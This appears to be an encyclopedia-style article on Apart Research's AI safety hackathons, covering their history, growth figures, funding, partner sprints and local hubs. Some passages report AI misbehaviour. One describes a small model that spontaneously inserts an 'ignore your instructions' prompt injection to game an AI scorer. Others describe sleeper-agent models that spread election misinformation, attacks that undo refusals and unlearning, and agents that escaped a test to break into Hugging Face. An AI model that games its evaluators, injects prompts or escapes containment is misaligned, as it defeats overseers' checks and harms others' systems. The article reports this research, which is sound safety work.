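# Apart Sprints: Apart Research's AI safety hackathons and their local hubs

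## How the Alignment Jams became the Apart Sprints

Apart Sprints are weekend research hackathons on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Apart Research, a nonprofit that works mostly online, has run them since autumn 2022, at first under the name Alignment Jams. Small teams do a short research project, rather than building software as in a typical hackathon, and each submits a written report for judges to score. Anyone can join from home or at a hub, where local organisers bring participants together.

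Besides running the Sprints, Apart Research does its own research on harmful manipulation by advanced AI, according to its *About* page. It also offers Fellowships, in which selected people develop a project further over several months. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey is the chief executive. Esben Kran, who founded Apart and led it through its first years, now sits on the board.

### A sprint from sign-up to prizes

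Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), due to take place online from 11 to 13 December, is a fair example of the current format. Its subject is how people who respond to security incidents can tell whether a human is steering an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) that turns up in an attack. Apart organises the event with Abarian, a security research lab. Joining is free and requires a name, an email address and a location. Questions about the person's job and experience of AI safety, from none at all to published work, are optional. If someone recruits a friend through a personal link and the friend wins a prize, the recruiter receives the same amount.

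*Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons*, a forum post from March 2023, gives the weekend's timetable. The introduction and a guest researcher's talk began at six on Friday evening, Central European time. People without a team could then look for one, and work began at half past seven. Teams had one to five members. Reports were due at four on Monday morning, and the winners presented their projects at a ceremony on Wednesday. The organisers also welcomed submissions from people who had only a few hours to spare.

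Each team bases its project on a track, one of the sprint's research themes. The December event has three: collecting traces of real agent activity, simulating agents whose controller is known in advance, and developing methods to tell the cases apart. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), held in November on the failures that emerge when many agents interact, had four. For the December sprint, Apart prescribes no methods and welcomes work that crosses tracks, and a team can tick every track that fits on the submission form.

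Each team must submit a short abstract and a PDF report, and state whether it is interested in publishing. Code, slides and a recorded presentation are optional. The deadline is 11:59 on Sunday night "Anywhere on Earth", meaning the last time zone where it is still Sunday, so a team in London has until about noon on Monday.

The judges then read the reports. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Tim Schipper (2026) describes judging eight reports at a September 2026 sprint on responding to AI incidents. Apart had told him to expect twenty to thirty minutes per report, including written feedback, and he found that about right. He gave each report three scores from one to five and wrote a critique that went to the team without his name on it. Apart aims to send every team feedback, but can do so only if the assigned judge files a review. Schipper thought two of his eight reports "stood up properly",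 which he called normal for a weekend.

Prizes are modest. The November sprint offered $4,000 in its global round, with half going to first place and $200 each to fourth and fifth. The December sprint has $8,000 in cash across its tracks, plus credits for a sponsor's software platform. Winners also get a faster route into the Apart Fellowship.

### The first hackathons and the new name

Apart announced its first hackathon on 12 September 2022 in *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon*, which already called the event "this Alignment Jam". Participants were to study language models from the outside, much as a cognitive psychologist studies people, by giving them tasks and looking for patterns in the answers. The idea came from a post by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who is now on Apart's board. The organisers also wanted to test whether a hackathon could produce real results,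 give participants research experience, and scale as a way into the field. If it went well, they expected to repeat it with other research topics.

The language model hackathon began on 30 September. According to *Results from the language model hackathon*, posted on 10 October, 15 participants submitted seven projects after 44 hours of work. Some participants worked at a single physical site and the rest on an online meeting platform. The organisers gave out $2,000 in prizes. One team wrote 123 prompts designed to draw harmful advice from GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. The team rated 115 of the answers dangerous, while OpenAI's own warning system flagged 22. Another team raised the model's accuracy on a reasoning task from 35% to 81% by adding the words "Let's think step by step", a prompt that others had already introduced. A reader liked the demonstration but replied that it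 needed a few more experiments before anyone called it surprising. That seems a reasonable description of a good weekend project, which can produce an interesting result but leave most of the controls still to do.

The second hackathon, on 11–13 November, was about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Join the interpretability research hackathon* offered places online and in London, Aarhus and Tallinn. The third, in mid-December, was about testing AI systems, and Apart Research counted 34 participants and 11 projects. By March 2023, the organisers listed 12 in-person locations for one weekend.

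In a mid-2023 funding request, Apart Research wrote that the hackathons were "initiated in November 2022", which is about six weeks too late if the September event counts. Apart most likely left that event out as a trial run. In a later application, from around the end of 2023, it counted 19 sprints since November 2022, 17 of them in 2023. The other two match the November and December 2022 hackathons, which fits this explanation.

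The name changed gradually, some time between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Kran (2023), in *Alignment Jam*, was still collecting forum posts under the old name on 16 May 2023. The application from around the end of that year uses both names, with "Research Sprints (Alignment Jams)" as a heading and "The Apart sprints" at the start of the text below it. When Kran last edited the description on LessWrong's *Apart Research* page, on 18 July 2024, it used only the new name. Apart Research's undated GitHub profile also lists "Apart Sprints" among its programmes.

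Apart seems not to have announced the change. The closest thing to a notice is an undated editorial remark on LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page, which proposes merging two tags because of "the updated name" but doesn't explain why the name changed. The old name may have become too narrow. "Alignment" usually refers to the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and by March 2023 the hackathons also covered governance. On GitHub, Apart described the sprints as being "for AI security and governance". Apart may also have wanted the name to match that of the Apart Lab, as the Fellowship was then called. The evidence for both explanations is circumstantial.

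### What the cumulative figures add up to

Apart has published running totals at irregular intervals, mostly when it was asking for money. All the figures below are its own.

| Date | Participants | Sprints | Projects or reports | Where Apart gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 900+ | 13 | 168 | Funding request |
| About end of 2023 | 1,248 | 19 | 209 | Funding application |
| Mid-2025 | 3,000 to 3,500 | 42 | 485 | Fundraising campaign and impact report |
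| November 2025 | 5,000+ | 45 | 485 | Appeal to donors |
| Early 2026 | 6,000+ | 55 "events" | not given | Meetup listing |
| October 2026 | 8,700+ | "50+" | 1,700+ | *About* page |

The growth is real, but several of Apart's figures are inconsistent. The clearest case is the total of 485 reports, which Apart gave for 42 sprints in mid-2025 and again for 45 sprints in November, although the three additional sprints must have produced some reports. Apart described the numbers in its November appeal as updated that month, so presumably someone updated the participant and sprint counts but not the report count. The sprint count is also doubtful, because Apart wrote in the same appeal that it had run five hackathons since June, while the totals allow for only three.

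The count of 55 is also odd because it would mean ten new sprints in roughly two months, after a year in which Apart Research had run far fewer than that per quarter. Apart gave the figure on Meetup, a site for local gatherings, in an advertisement for a hackathon at the end of January 2026. Perhaps "events" here includes some local gatherings. In mid-2023, Apart counted 13 hackathons but more than 69 events, because one hackathon can run in many places at once. The later figure of "50+" sprints is compatible with 55 and may just be a rounder number.

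The largest increase is in projects, from 485 to more than 1,700 in eleven months. Apart doesn't break down the new total by event, so any explanation has to come from figures for individual sprints, which have become bigger. Up to mid-2025, the average sprint had about 80 participants and produced 11 or 12 reports. The November 2025 sprint alone had over 1,000 participants, by Apart's count. AI Safety Tracker's *AI Control Hackathon 2026* lists more than 700 participants and 126 projects for a March 2026 sprint on AI control (methods for keeping an AI system in check even if it is working against its operators), though that site only aggregates information from elsewhere. Schipper reports 971 sign-ups and 234 entries for September 2026. Seven sprints of about that size would be enough to produce the roughly 1,200 additional projects.

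The ratio of participants to projects offers a rough check. Measured from November 2025, Apart gained about 3,700 participants and 1,215 projects, or three participants per project. That is lower than in the March sprint, which had between five and six, and the September sprint, which had four sign-ups per entry. But if the figure of 485 projects actually dated from mid-2025, participants should be counted from then too. The gain is then about 5,200 participants for the same 1,215 projects, or 4.3 per project, which is in line with the individual events. An outdated project count in November 2025, followed by much larger sprints, would therefore explain the jump without any change in how Apart counts, though such a change remains possible.

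It is also unclear who counts as a "participant" in these totals. Signing up is free and carries no commitment, and some people who register never take part. Someone who comes to three sprints may be counted once or three times. The number of submissions is the most reliable of the three measures because each one is a document that somebody wrote.

### Grants, costs and the shortfall of 2025

A group called Nonlinear donated $1,000 to the first hackathon's prize pool. In 2022, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons, or about $32,500 per event. The events had a few dozen participants or fewer at the time.

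Apart also sought money from small donors. In mid-2023 it asked for $50,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund to run five hackathons over six months, including $35,000 for a project manager and $10,000 for prizes. One backer, Renan Araujo, had run a hackathon with Apart for Brazilian students. He explained that he was funding the search for talent and was less sure about the quality of the research. Kran replied that judges had generally been pleasantly surprised by the work, given how little time the teams had.

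Costs rose quickly as Apart took on staff. Around the end of 2023, it needed $164,000 to run the whole organisation for six months. By mid-2025, its annual budget was $954,800, nearly three times that rate, with 73% going to eight full-time posts. Apart had raised about $680,000 over the previous year, but that money was due to run out in June. It launched a public campaign to raise the full annual budget and set $238,700 as the minimum for three more months of research and events. It warned that it would have to disband the team without new funding.

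Donors wanted to know how an established group had ended up with no reserve. Kran answered that Apart had been confident of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported it before, and had not realised that the fund was itself short of money. He said that Apart's application was the second-highest rated of those its grant officer at the fund handled, but that the fund turned it down because of the size of the request. Open Philanthropy had contributed less than he had hoped, though he denied a rumour that it had withdrawn support. Funders had also been slow to reply, so the campaign started very late.

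Kran also admitted to mistakes. Apart had hired on the assumption that its funding would keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024, and he thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. He also said it had spent too little time with funders in San Francisco and London and had not told people enough about its results. This is the applicant's own account, and a funder might give more weight to doubts about the work itself, but the budgets are consistent with what he said about hiring.

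Apart survived in a smaller form. During the campaign, Apart Research said that Kran had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive, and that his main task was to find a successor while he built a for-profit sister organisation called Seldon. Apart also planned to hold sprints more often. By November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half the number in the campaign budget, and was running its largest sprint up to then.

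In that month's appeal Apart estimated that $12,500 would pay for one more hackathon for 300 or more people, or about $42 each. During the summer campaign it had asked for $50,000 for three sprints, almost $17,000 apiece, and $200 for three participants, or $67 each. The drop in cost per participant is plausible, because an online event costs little more with 600 people than with 300, and Apart said it could take two or three times as many participants with minimal extra spending. But these are round numbers from fundraising appeals. The $42 excludes the $400 of free computing that partners gave each team, and it is unclear how much of the staff's salaries it covers. It is best read as the cost of adding a sprint when other funders already pay for the organisation.

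### Who takes part

During the campaign, Kran also responded to the view that Apart is a talent pipeline for undergraduates, which he thought had hurt it with funders. He said that Apart makes most of its difference for mid-career people from neighbouring technical fields. He wrote that most sprint participants were graduate students or further along, and estimated from memory that about 30% to 40% were mid-career technical people, a figure he said he could double-check.

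If that estimate is right, the undergraduate label is wrong, but mid-career people are still a minority of those who come. Kran's reply makes separate claims about who attends and who gets the most out of it afterwards. Apart has been consistent about wanting mid-career professionals, and addressed its invitation to the November 2022 hackathon to them, though anyone could attend, including people who cannot code. But it has also recruited university groups as hosts since its first event, and its 2023 sites included Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, so a visitor to a hub could easily have met mostly students.

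Better data may exist, since the sign-up form asks about jobs and experience, but people can leave those questions blank. Apart does publish the geographical spread. In October 2026 it counted more than 120 nationalities across its programmes, which include the Fellowships as well as the sprints.

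## Sprints run with partner organisations

Apart runs many of its Sprints with a partner, usually a research group, charity or company that wants people to work on a particular question. In its November 2025 appeal, Apart told donors that partners could commission a hackathon, a fellowship or both on topics they cared about. It said the partners could then see what ideas and people emerged, and mentor the most promising ones, without running a programme of their own. METR, which evaluates AI models, used a hackathon to collect test tasks and look for staff. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had participants try its tools.

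Apart provides the website, format and participants, and the partner contributes some mix of a question, speakers, judges and prize money. In June 2024, for example, Apart and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran a hackathon on detecting deception. According to *Finding deception in language models*, Apollo's chief executive gave the keynote and one of its research scientists gave another talk.

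A sprint can have several partners. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for an April 2026 sprint with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. Each of the four tracks had its own sponsor, which also contributed mentors and judges. More than 40 judges were to review the submissions. Prizes totalled $6,000, and top teams could get a fast track into the Apart Fellowship or a fellowship run by CBAI, which sponsored the track on screening DNA orders.

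Sprints have a fairly clear appeal for a partner that is hiring. Each weekend report is a sample of someone's work on the partner's own problem, and other people have already sorted the good reports from the rest.

### AI and democracy, May 2024

The AI x Democracy sprint of 3 to 5 May 2024 had a looser arrangement, in which Apart seems to have set the question itself. Apart thought researchers had done surprisingly little to demonstrate concrete risks from AI to democratic institutions, so it asked teams to build demonstrations and extrapolate from them to the late 2020s. There seem to have been no formal tracks, but Apart suggested ideas, such as a language model with hidden behaviour that starts on election day, or one that drafts harmless-looking bills with harmful side effects. ACX, presumably the grants programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten, supported the $2,000 in prizes.

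By Apart's count, 153 people signed up and about 60 of them, or two in five, submitted a total of 23 reports. Participants joined online and from nine places, including Groningen, Hanoi and Cape Town.

The judges picked four winners. The one closest to the brief was "Artificial Advocates", by Sam Patterson, Jeremy Dolan, Simon Wisdom and Maten. US federal agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, and the team showed two ways to abuse this process with a language model. One method produced realistic comments in bulk. The other forged polished letters from influential organisations, with letterhead. In the team's small survey, people were often unsure which comments were genuine. Kran praised the use of 38 human subjects but suggested a proper statistical model for the results. He thought the team had enough for a paper. He also thought agencies might have to fall back on checking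 how many messages came from similar internet addresses.

Mayowa Osibodu built a tool that finds misinformation in a text and then writes two replies, one to correct it and one to amplify it. The point was that a model good enough at correcting misinformation is also good at amplifying it. The judges liked the idea but suggested further work. Kran wanted to know how accurate the replies were, and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier of Apart wanted to measure whether such a tool changed what people posted. Nora Petrova and Jord Nguyen worked on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers them. They demonstrated such models spreading misinformation near an election, secretly cooperating in debates, and using what people had said about themselves to scam them.

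The remaining winner had little to do with democracy. Kyle Gabriel Reynoso, Ivan Enclonar and Lexley Maree Villasis tested "unlearning", which removes hazardous knowledge from a model rather than just making it refuse to share it. They asked whether a known method for switching off refusals would also restore the knowledge. Simon Lermen, one of the judges, read the results as support for unlearning, and another, Nina Rimsky, wanted to see the same attack tried on other unlearning techniques. The team used models trained on a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, and Alice Gatti of the Center for AI Safety had spoken about the same benchmark in the sprint's opening talk. A speaker's subject can probably influence what teams work on even when the sprint has a different theme, though this team may have had the idea already.

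Demonstrating how to flood a public consultation with fake comments also shows others how to do it. Apart told participants that projects could pose a risk if people spread them irresponsibly, encouraged them to include countermeasures, and said it applied its Responsible Disclosure Policy to all its events. It still linked to the code of all four winners. For the 2026 biosecurity sprint, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues describe a stricter plan to review every submission before release and limit any code or data that would make misuse easier. They also rejected proposed tracks that would have had teams directly stress-test biosafety measures. The difference seems reasonable, since fake comments do much less damage than a pathogen.

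### Verifying international agreements, January 2026

The Technical AI Governance Challenge, held from 30 January to 1 February 2026, had partners with a much more direct stake in the subject. They were Lucid Computing and the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety nonprofit. According to *Lucid Computing*, a profile by the research mentoring programme MATS, the company's interests include letting an outsider confirm which AI model ran on which hardware without seeing the model's inner workings or its input data.

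That is close to the question of the whole sprint. Countries may want agreements on how companies develop AI, but they are unlikely to sign if nobody can check compliance, or if checking means handing over trade secrets. Participants were to build tools that would make checking possible. There were five tracks:

- hardware verification, such as a monitor that detects training runs above a legal threshold of computing power;
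- compliance proofs, including "zero-knowledge" methods, which prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it;
- risk thresholds, such as a common vocabulary for the different danger levels that AI companies use;
- international coordination, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model;
- research governance, meaning ways to spot dangerous capabilities in research before publication.

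The cash prizes came to only $2,000, but the other rewards were worth more, at least to people looking for work. In its advertisement on Meetup, Apart Research promised each team $400 in computing credits and offered winners a fast track to interviews for four named engineering jobs at Lucid in San Francisco. There were also fast tracks to the Apart Fellowship and a fellowship at MIRI. Brewer and Barnett (2025) explained in *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* that the MIRI fellowship lasted eight weeks and paid $1,200 a week. The total of $9,600 was nearly five times the prize pool, although a fast track guaranteed only an interview. Participants could meet possible employers before writing anything, because Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the announcement, spoke at the sprint's Berkeley site and Lucid's co-founder Kristian Rönn gave the keynote.

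Turnout is harder to establish. *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* invited people in the Bay Area to join "500+ builders globally", which was a forecast. The events site Luma lists 40 people as having gone to the Berkeley site, ten to London, where Apart Research was also the host, and six to the Montréal edition. These figures may count registrations rather than attendance. If the forecast was roughly right, the great majority took part online or at other sites. Apart did expect many reports, since it warned that it could not guarantee everyone written feedback.

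### Incident response and the judging of 234 reports

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. From 11 to 13 September, Apart held the AI Incident Response Sprint with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre whose director had spoken at the January event. Teams were to turn the public evidence from the break-in into methods that "defenders and regulators can actually use", according to a Toronto site's listing for the *AI Incident Response Sprint* (2026). The sprint required no background in incident response. It drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries, about ten times as many entries as the democracy sprint.

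Reading 234 reports once, at twenty to thirty minutes each, takes 78 to 117 hours. If every judge took eight, as Tim Schipper did, Apart would need about 30 judges to read every report once. This is why partners who can supply judges are so useful, but having that many judges also makes consistency between them a serious problem.

Apart publishes a scoring guide to make judging more consistent. Judges give separate scores from one to five for impact and innovation, for execution, and for presentation. A three means "solid hackathon work", or what a competent team should manage in a weekend. A five is exceptional, and Apart expects no more than about 5% to 10% of projects to earn one on any criterion. Schipper thought this better than most review processes he had known, because judges who give too many fives can see that their scoring is off.

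He was more worried about his own standards shifting as he read. He read seven reports in one long evening and the eighth the next day, and suspected that he would be more generous to a report with a handsome layout and harsher late at night. So before he opened the first report, he wrote a list of questions, such as whether an outsider could check the central claim, and counted each question towards only one score. He also took limits from the guide. Under it, a report could not get a three for execution unless the team acknowledged its limitations, however good the rest was. He then wrote one sentence explaining each project's score, to compare with later reports.

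Finally, Schipper ran a short script that compared the average scores of the first four reports with those of the last four. Impact rose from 2.50 to 3.00, execution from 2.25 to 2.50, and presentation, which rose most, from 2.50 to 3.25. He concluded that his bar for clarity had dropped by three quarters of a point without his noticing.

Eight reports are too few to support that conclusion. A rise of 0.75 across four reports is three points in total, and the later reports may have been clearer. His presentation scores were one 1, one 2, four 3s and two 4s. Of the 70 ways to divide those scores into a first and a second half, 36 produce a gap of at least 0.75 in one direction or the other. A judge with steady standards who read these reports in random order would therefore produce a gap this large about half the time.

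Schipper then reread the four early reports against his sentences and decided that he had been too harsh on two of them. This is the better evidence, but it isn't independent confirmation, because he had already seen the script's result. It was still a sensible use of the script, which could flag a score but not change it. To find out whether judges in general become more lenient, Apart could compare early and late scores across all judges, provided that they read their reports in random order.

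### Multi-agent safety, 2023 to 2026

The Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon is the clearest example of a partner using a sprint's output. Apart held it in 2023 with the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds and does research on cooperation between AI systems. The foundation was preparing a large report on what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, and it needed demonstrations. Lausanne AI Alignment's *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL* advertised co-authorship of the report as a prize for anyone whose demonstration fitted into it. Lewis Hammond, the report's lead author, gave the opening talk with Kran and discussed projects with the teams on Saturday and Sunday.

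*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al.), a February 2025 report with 44 authors, distinguishes three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude.

Apart has told donors that the hackathon's results contributed to the report. Hammond and colleagues confirm this in one sentence, writing that the case studies were "partially generated" at the event, but they do not say which ones. Most of the case studies come from history or earlier research, and only three are new experiments, so the hackathon's contribution is probably among those three. Each has a named contributor, and two of those contributors have no other listed role, which would fit the offer of co-authorship. Apart was also involved more directly, as Hoelscher-Obermaier helped organise and edit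 the report and Kran contributed to the introduction.

One of the new experiments, by Sumeet Motwani, tested two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, that had extra training on different traffic rules. One was trained on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Each model controlled a car on a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind, and chose its moves based on a written description of the scene. The two blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for a pair of ordinary GPT-3.5 models. The high failure rate is not very surprising, since the training taught them to move to opposite sides, but the experiment does show that neither model reliably adapted to the other. Hammond and colleagues present it only as a simple illustration.

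Alexander Meinke's experiment had a less predictable result. He trained a small language model on 120 short texts that mentioned that people can manipulate language models by telling them to ignore their instructions and output a particular number. He then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score on a scale from 0 to 10. When the model had been told that another language model would do the scoring, about 4% of its reviews contained the trick and got a score of 1,000, although nobody had told it to cheat. None of its reviews contained the trick when the scorer was supposed to be human. When asked to get the lowest score instead, the model adapted the trick to get minus 1,000, which was not in its training examples. Further training that rewarded high scores made the attempts much more frequent.

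The two organisations held another hackathon in 2024. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, some of the teams in a later competition on cooperation between language models first met there.

By 2026 the subject was much less theoretical. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which Anderson wrote for the foundation, lists the Hugging Face break-in as one of three prominent recent incidents in which several agents worked together. Its first lesson is that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Apart made the same point, citing the 2025 report, when it announced the Swarm Alignment Hackathon of 6 to 8 November 2026. This time the co-organiser was the AI Alignment Foundation, which funds alignment research, in partnership with the technology company AE Studio.

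The four tracks covered test environments that keep agents contained, how groups of agents organise themselves, more robust infrastructure (such as identities that agents cannot easily change), and oversight of whole groups of agents. Participants could also work with real records of agent activity, including logs from the web, which hardly existed at the time of the 2023 event.

AE Studio hosted a separate round at its offices in Los Angeles. Apart Research offered another $4,000 there, on top of the $4,000 in global prizes, and had the audience vote after short presentations. Only people who could get to Los Angeles could compete for the local prizes, and because the same project counted in both rounds, a team there could win twice. The event was probably also a good way for AE Studio to meet potential recruits.

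### How partners affect the choice of topics

The Agent Attribution Hackathon, scheduled for 11 to 13 December 2026, is an example of a sprint that closely matches its backers' interests. Its co-organiser, Abarian, builds early-warning systems for cases where people lose control of an AI, so a way to spot agents that nobody is steering would be directly useful to it. The judges will reward, among other things, catching problems before they do harm. Apart Research, which is hiring a researcher on AI cyber threats, will invite the top teams to interviews or fellowship conversations with Abarian and Apart.

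The four sponsors are the AI Alignment Foundation; White Circle, which sells tools for controlling how AI models and their users behave; Redberry Labs, which stress-tests agents; and Adaption, which sells a platform for training custom models. Adaption is giving every participant $500 in credits and each member of a winning team $1,000. If a few hundred people take part, the face value of those credits will far exceed the $8,000 in cash, but credits cost Adaption less than their face value and introduce people to its product.

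The matching prizes for referrals also encourage people to invite the kind of participants a hiring partner wants to meet. A referrer gets a prize only if the friend they invited wins, so they have a reason to choose friends who might win. These prizes could raise the cost by up to $8,000 if every winner came through a friend's link.

Questions shaped by partners can still be good ones. Investigators need to know whether a human is behind an attack, and a partner's willingness to pay is some evidence that somebody will use the answer. Apart also keeps some say over the topics, as it did when the biosecurity organisers turned down risky tracks. Sometimes it picks a topic from its own research, such as AI manipulation, the subject of a January 2026 hackathon that drew more than 500 participants and 70 projects.

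The more likely problem is that some questions get left out. A question is easier to turn into a sprint if a company sells something related to it or a research group is hiring for it. This link was explicit when Apart joined Juniper Ventures and others for a sprint on safety startups. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety* gives the organisers' view that the companies worth having are those whose profits depend entirely on making AI safer. Work that criticises such companies, or that nobody could sell, has no obvious sponsor, so Apart would have to pay for it out of general funds, which nearly ran out in 2025.

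Partners can also run hackathons without Apart. The AI Alignment Foundation and AE Studio are running their own *AI Alignment Hackathon* from 7 to 12 December, with a hub in Montréal. Its last two days overlap with the Apart sprint that the foundation is sponsoring.

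## Local hubs and the Global South hackathon of June 2026

Partners help decide what a sprint is about, while hubs mostly affect who comes and how they spend the weekend. Apart supplies the topic, website, online talks, judging and prizes. The hub's organisers find a room, recruit people nearby and usually provide food and some mentoring.

A hub can be simple. For a July 2025 sprint on AI safety and physics, a Toronto group offered a coworking space, coffee and tea, but no meals. According to Trajectory Labs' *Apart Research Hackathon* (2025), participants had to register with Apart and set Toronto as their location, which put them in touch with the local team. The group advised them to register a week early so they could join Apart's brainstorming sessions and arrive with an idea and teammates.

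Some hubs also have their own registration. For its *AI Security Hackathon* (2025), the German student group AI Safety Saarland told people to register with both the hub and Apart. Anyone who did not register with Apart could not win a prize.

### From three sites to fifteen local groups

The number of in-person sites grew from three in November 2022 to 12 for a weekend on AI governance from 24 to 26 March 2023. The invitation named 14 places, perhaps because it also advertised a hackathon in April. The organisers called the March event an "ideathon" because participants wrote proposals on set policy problems instead of running experiments. Apart Research had counted more than 30 locations by mid-2023, and by early 2026 the total on its Meetup page was over 200.

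In 2023, Renan Araujo ran a hackathon for Brazilian students on behalf of Condor Camp, which looks for people who might work on AI safety. In a comment on Apart Research's funding request he dated it to April, but his description fits the March ideathon. Condor Camp had considered running a hackathon alone but decided that finding good questions, speakers and mentors would take too much work. Apart did that work, and Condor Camp brought together about 30 people. One of them, a former camp member who was not working on AI governance at the time, led a team, received an honorary prize and used the project to get into a fellowship at CHERI, a Swiss organisation that works on existential risk.

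Araujo also thought this reduced work for the field as a whole, because mentors and judges can do their work once for all the sites. Erin Robertson, who hosted three of the hackathons in London, similarly said in another comment that she could offer technical content without putting much effort into guiding participants herself.

In the 2024–25 academic year, Georgia Tech's AI safety student group added a safety track to the university's main AI hackathon instead of hosting a sprint, with support from Apart and Anthropic. The whole event had about 350 participants, according to Yixiong's *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*. Sixteen teams, or about 50 people, entered the safety track, but Yixiong considered only six of the projects solid. Teams could enter as many tracks as they liked, so many of the other submissions had little to do with safety.

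Yixiong's main regret was that the group had not been more visible at the venue. People usually chose a project on the first day and ignored written announcements, so the best time to pitch the track was when they checked in. A stall and in-person speakers might have doubled the number of solid projects. The hackathon's main organisers had also treated the track as a chore. But a general hackathon reaches people who would never sign up for one about AI safety. Yixiong and Parv report in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that about half of those who submitted to the track later took the group's introductory course or became engaged members. This was partly because the top two teams won automatic places on the course.

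In November 2025, Apart ran a sprint with BlueDot Impact on "defensive acceleration", which means building technology to protect people from threats such as engineered pathogens and AI-assisted hacking. Apart Research listed 15 local groups and over $20,000 in prizes. By then, hubs varied widely. The London hub, described in BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon* (2025), expected more than 70 people for the full weekend and offered all meals. The San Francisco hub, described in BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025), lasted one day and had its own judges. It opened at 10:30 am, teams submitted by 6 pm, and the organisers announced the winners at 7 pm.

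The San Francisco guest list shows that 156 people attended. The lists for other hubs show 26 people at Trajectory Labs' *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon* in Toronto, 14 at Durham AI Safety Initiative's *DAISI AI Security Hackathon* (2025), 13 at AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart* (2025) in Cape Town and five at the *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon* in Montréal. The total is 214 people, nearly three quarters of them in San Francisco. Even allowing for London and the other hubs not counted here, most of the sprint's 1,000 or more participants probably worked online.

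### The June 2026 hackathon

Apart held the Global South AI Safety Hackathon from 19 to 21 June 2026, with support from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Most AI safety researchers work in a handful of countries, and the aim was to bring in people from Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The hackathon had 328 sign-ups and eight hubs at the time of Ethereum Hub's *AI Safety & Cybersecurity*, a warm-up talk in the Brazilian city of Florianópolis. It ended with 17 hubs and 216 submissions, according to *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026).

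The hubs ranged from a coworking space in Bengaluru to a hostel in Florianópolis. Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* listed 81 guests for Bengaluru before the event, while Apart Research listed three for Florianópolis. The hub in Santa Cruz, Bolivia, planned to stream Apart's keynotes and mentoring sessions, according to Apart Research's *Apart Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026).

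Hub organisers had more influence over the content than usual. According to AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, those in Latin America met to agree on four tracks: AI security, technical AI safety, responsible AI and AI governance. Gelves proposed a further theme, lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers in Bogotá and Mexico also recruited judges, which Apart normally does.

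### Bogotá

Jose Gelves, a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon, began organising the Bogotá hub six weeks before it opened. He used AI agents to build a website, find local technology groups and write to about 50 professors. The hub had about 40 places, and 179 people applied.

Gelves asked all applicants what problem they wanted to work on and how they would start. He accepted about 60, expecting some not to come, and 33 arrived on Friday. On Sunday, the day of a national election, 24 were still working, and 12 of them stayed until five in the morning to finish. Altogether, 25 people submitted 11 reports.

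He recommends the extra question to other organisers and says it predicts report quality better than credentials do. That may be true, but he can't tell from his own hub, because he chose people partly by their answers and so never saw what most of the people with weak answers would have written.

The weekend cost about $3,430, or $104 for each person who came on the first day. Seven meals cost $1,594, nearly half of the total. Renting a large house where people from other cities could sleep cost $528. Gelves also spent about $180 on LinkedIn advertisements, which brought in one application. Apart paid roughly $3,030, and AI Safety Colombia, the group behind the hub, paid the rest.

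These figures leave out the prizes, judging and platform, which Apart covered centrally, and the organiser's time, which was unpaid. Including that time could raise the cost per person considerably. If Gelves had been paid for a hypothetical 100 hours at $20 an hour, the cost would have been about $165 per person.

Gelves describes several things that went wrong. He left the opening talk to a volunteer without checking the material, and the talk went poorly. The internet connection was unreliable. Participants paid for their own computing credits because he had not arranged any. He had not published a list of who was coming and what they wanted to build, so people struggled to form teams, and one strong participant dropped out partly for that reason. The in-person mentors were mostly governance experts, while the best technical mentors were available only online.

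All 16 people who answered Apart's survey were satisfied, and 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety work. But they were fewer than half of those who came on Friday, and people who left early were probably less likely to reply. Gelves advises treating the career figure with caution.

His hub won two of the six $1,000 prizes and two of the seven honourable mentions. One prize went to a dataset of attacks in which Colombian armed groups used modified commercial drones, and the other to a study of which steps in a model's reasoning lead to social bias. The honourable mentions went to a project on why models refuse harmful requests less reliably when they work as agents, and to a test for bias in transitional justice, the legal process that deals with abuses after a conflict.

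### Mérida and Guadalajara

AI Safety México ran two hubs at once and aimed them at beginners. Of the 106 people who registered, 65 took part: 44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara and three online. They submitted 19 projects. None of the participants had published or done research on AI safety before.

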